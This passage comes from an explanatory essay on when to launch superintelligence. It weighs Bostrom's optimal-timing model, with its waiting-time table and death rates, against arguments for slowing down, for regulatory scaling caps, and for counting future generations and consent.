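where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ is the death rate after a successful launch, and r is the rate at which the risk falls. Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40, or 2.5%, and m₁ at 1/1,400, or 0.07%. If safety research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105 and people should launch when the risk reaches 19%. If it starts at 20%, they should wait only eight months.

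The table shows some of the best waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Risk removed by safety research each year | Initial risk of 5% | Initial risk of 20% | Initial risk of 50% | Initial risk of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

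Waits are short when safety research is very fast, because the risk soon becomes low. Unless the initial risk is extremely high, they are also short when safety research is very slow, because waiting reduces the risk so little.

Bostrom advises developers to move quickly towards AGI, then be ready to pause before using it widely, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to be most productive during the pause, because researchers can test the real system and use it to help with their work. In several of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months after AGI becomes available and 25% a year for the next twelve months, compared with 5 or 10% a year beforehand. In one of these scenarios, AGI is five years away and the initial risk is 20%. A planner who could choose the date would have AGI immediately, pause for 1.3 years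 and launch it 3.7 years ahead of schedule.

This result depends heavily on the burst of safety progress, which is a guess. Bostrom also thinks it may be hard to change the timing of AGI's arrival, and says that his analysis alone doesn't support any particular policy.

His constant death rate of 2.5% a year also overstates the harm of a short delay. It gives people an average of 40 more years, but most people die in old age, so far fewer than 2.5% would die in the first year. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.75% of the population each year, though the rate would rise as the people alive today grew older. If the death rate m₀ is 1% instead of 2.5%, people should launch when the risk falls to 8%, not 19%. With an initial risk of 20% and safety research removing 10% of the remaining risk each year, the best wait grows from eight months to more than eight years.

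A stronger argument for speed may be that a pause could backfire. Bostrom worries that people who pause too early will think it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it matters. Work could move into secret military programmes or to less careful countries. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI could advance very suddenly when the pause ended. He worries less about a leading developer using its lead to take extra precautions, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up.

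### The case for slowing down

People who favour slowing down mostly accept that delay has downsides. They argue that AI can be made much safer with more time, and that a mistake may be impossible to undo.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a technology that may prove good or harmful and that nobody can scale back. A company learns about the danger both by scaling the technology up and by waiting. The company may gain more than society from a success, or bear less of the harm from a failure. Koh and Sanguanmoo find that a regulator can get the best worst-case result by capping how far the company may scale up the technology in each period, and changing the cap as evidence arrives.

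The regulator can set a cap without knowing everything the company knows. A company with private reasons to think the technology is dangerous can stay below the cap, and society is no worse off for the extra caution. The cap also keeps a reckless company from going past it. Waiting is even more valuable if it gives people time to write laws or do safety research.

The model doesn't show how low the cap should be, and good early evidence could justify raising it quickly. Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion when he adds safety tests to his own model, where the best plan is to launch sooner if the AI keeps passing and later if it keeps failing.

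*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* illustrates how much a delay could lower the chance of catastrophe. In one of its plans, a company first uses all its computing power for safety research, then follows its original development path a year late. Its computing power doubles every six months, so by then capabilities research that would originally have taken half of the total takes only an eighth, and the company can use the rest for more safety research. This lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, even if safety research is only about as productive as the plan requires. Customers get nothing for the first two years, and lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years.

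By the earlier calculation, a year's delay is as bad for people as 1.4 percentage points of extra risk, even counting everyone who would die in the meantime. This plan removes 67 points, almost 50 times as much. But the 75%, like the productivity of safety research, is a judgment by the AI Futures Project. For someone who starts with a 1% risk, a delay can remove at most one point, so by this calculation they should reject a year's delay.

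One reader also objected that Bostrom treats other medical breakthroughs as a side case, when they could extend lives without the danger of superintelligence. Bostrom was answering a different comment, about preserving people's bodies so that later medicine could revive them, when he said that better treatments for ageing would be a good reason to wait longer, but that progress on them has been slow. AI too weak to take over might speed up that progress, which he sees as another reason to pause as late as possible.

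### Does speed change the risk or only its date?

Much of the disagreement is about whether going faster makes a catastrophe more likely or only makes it happen sooner. *Existential Risk and Growth* explains, in a passage 2PM quotes, that if acceleration only makes dangerous experiments happen earlier, the total risk stays the same. Likewise, a delay that adds no safety work would not lower the total risk.

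Even then, the date matters to people alive today. Suppose AI brings a single risk R of extinction whenever it arrives. If it arrives a year early, people swap a year at 6 units for a year at 8 that they live to see only if AI doesn't kill them. Before counting anyone who would die during the wait, the gain is

8 × (1 − R) − 6 = 2 − 8R

At a risk of 10%, the gain is 1.2 units instead of 2. At 25% it disappears, even though going faster does not increase the total risk.

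Faster progress can also lower total risk, if advanced technology removes other dangers. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that, up to some rate of growth, faster development makes society both richer and safer. But if nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and other existing dangers carry an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, and AI would remove all of it, getting AI a year earlier avoids only about 0.1 percentage points of risk. If rushing increased the risk from AI by more than that, humanity would be less likely to survive.

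*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* separates the danger of running an AI system from the danger of building a more powerful one. Slowing down increases the first danger because people live with each system for longer. It changes the second only if researchers learn something useful in the extra time. If safety research achieved nothing, slowing down would make a catastrophe more likely, but the research wouldn't have to achieve much. If the risk would otherwise be 20%, a year of research has to remove only 7% of it, or 1.4 percentage points, to justify the wait.

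### Whose welfare counts

Bostrom counts only the length and quality of the lives of people alive now. He leaves future generations for later work, and notes that his 2003 paper showed even very long delays could be best for them if the delays lowered the risk of extinction.

The result of his formula depends heavily on this choice. Suppose someone cares only about whether humanity survives, and dangers other than AI carry an extinction risk of 0.1% a year. Individual deaths no longer count as a cost of waiting, so the 2.5% in the formula becomes 0.1%, and m₁ becomes zero if AI removes the other dangers. If safety research removes 10% of the remaining AI risk each year, this person should launch only when the risk is below 1%. Starting from 20%, that takes 29 years, compared with Bostrom's eight months.

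Caring about future generations doesn't always mean waiting until the risk is that low. If safety research removes only 2% of the risk each year, the same person should launch at about 5% risk. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and warned that selfish people should be willing to take even larger risks.

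In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström argues that Bostrom's model misdescribes even the people it counts, because most people want more than long and pleasant lives for themselves. He doubts the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent, and he thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

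People would probably disagree about when to launch even if they cared only about themselves. Bostrom points out that old, sick or poor people have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. A government that gave extra weight to the worst off should therefore launch sooner. A majority vote could favor a later launch, since most people are neither old nor seriously ill.

In the comments on LessWrong's copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said he doesn't think the view that only existing people count is the whole truth, though it could be part of a more plausible view. One critic still objected that Bostrom's assumptions settle the answer in advance, because if only the living count and only AI can make them nearly immortal, they should gamble almost everything on AI. Bostrom replied that governments act more as if they served their existing citizens than as if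 they gave equal weight to everyone who might ever live.

The critic agreed that people don't care equally about future generations, but said this was very different from not minding extinction as long as everyone alive now is happy. The break-even example supports the critic. If ten future generations count for only 5% as much as people alive today, the loss from extinction doubles from 320 units to 640. Going a year faster would then justify about 0.3 percentage points of extra risk instead of 0.6.
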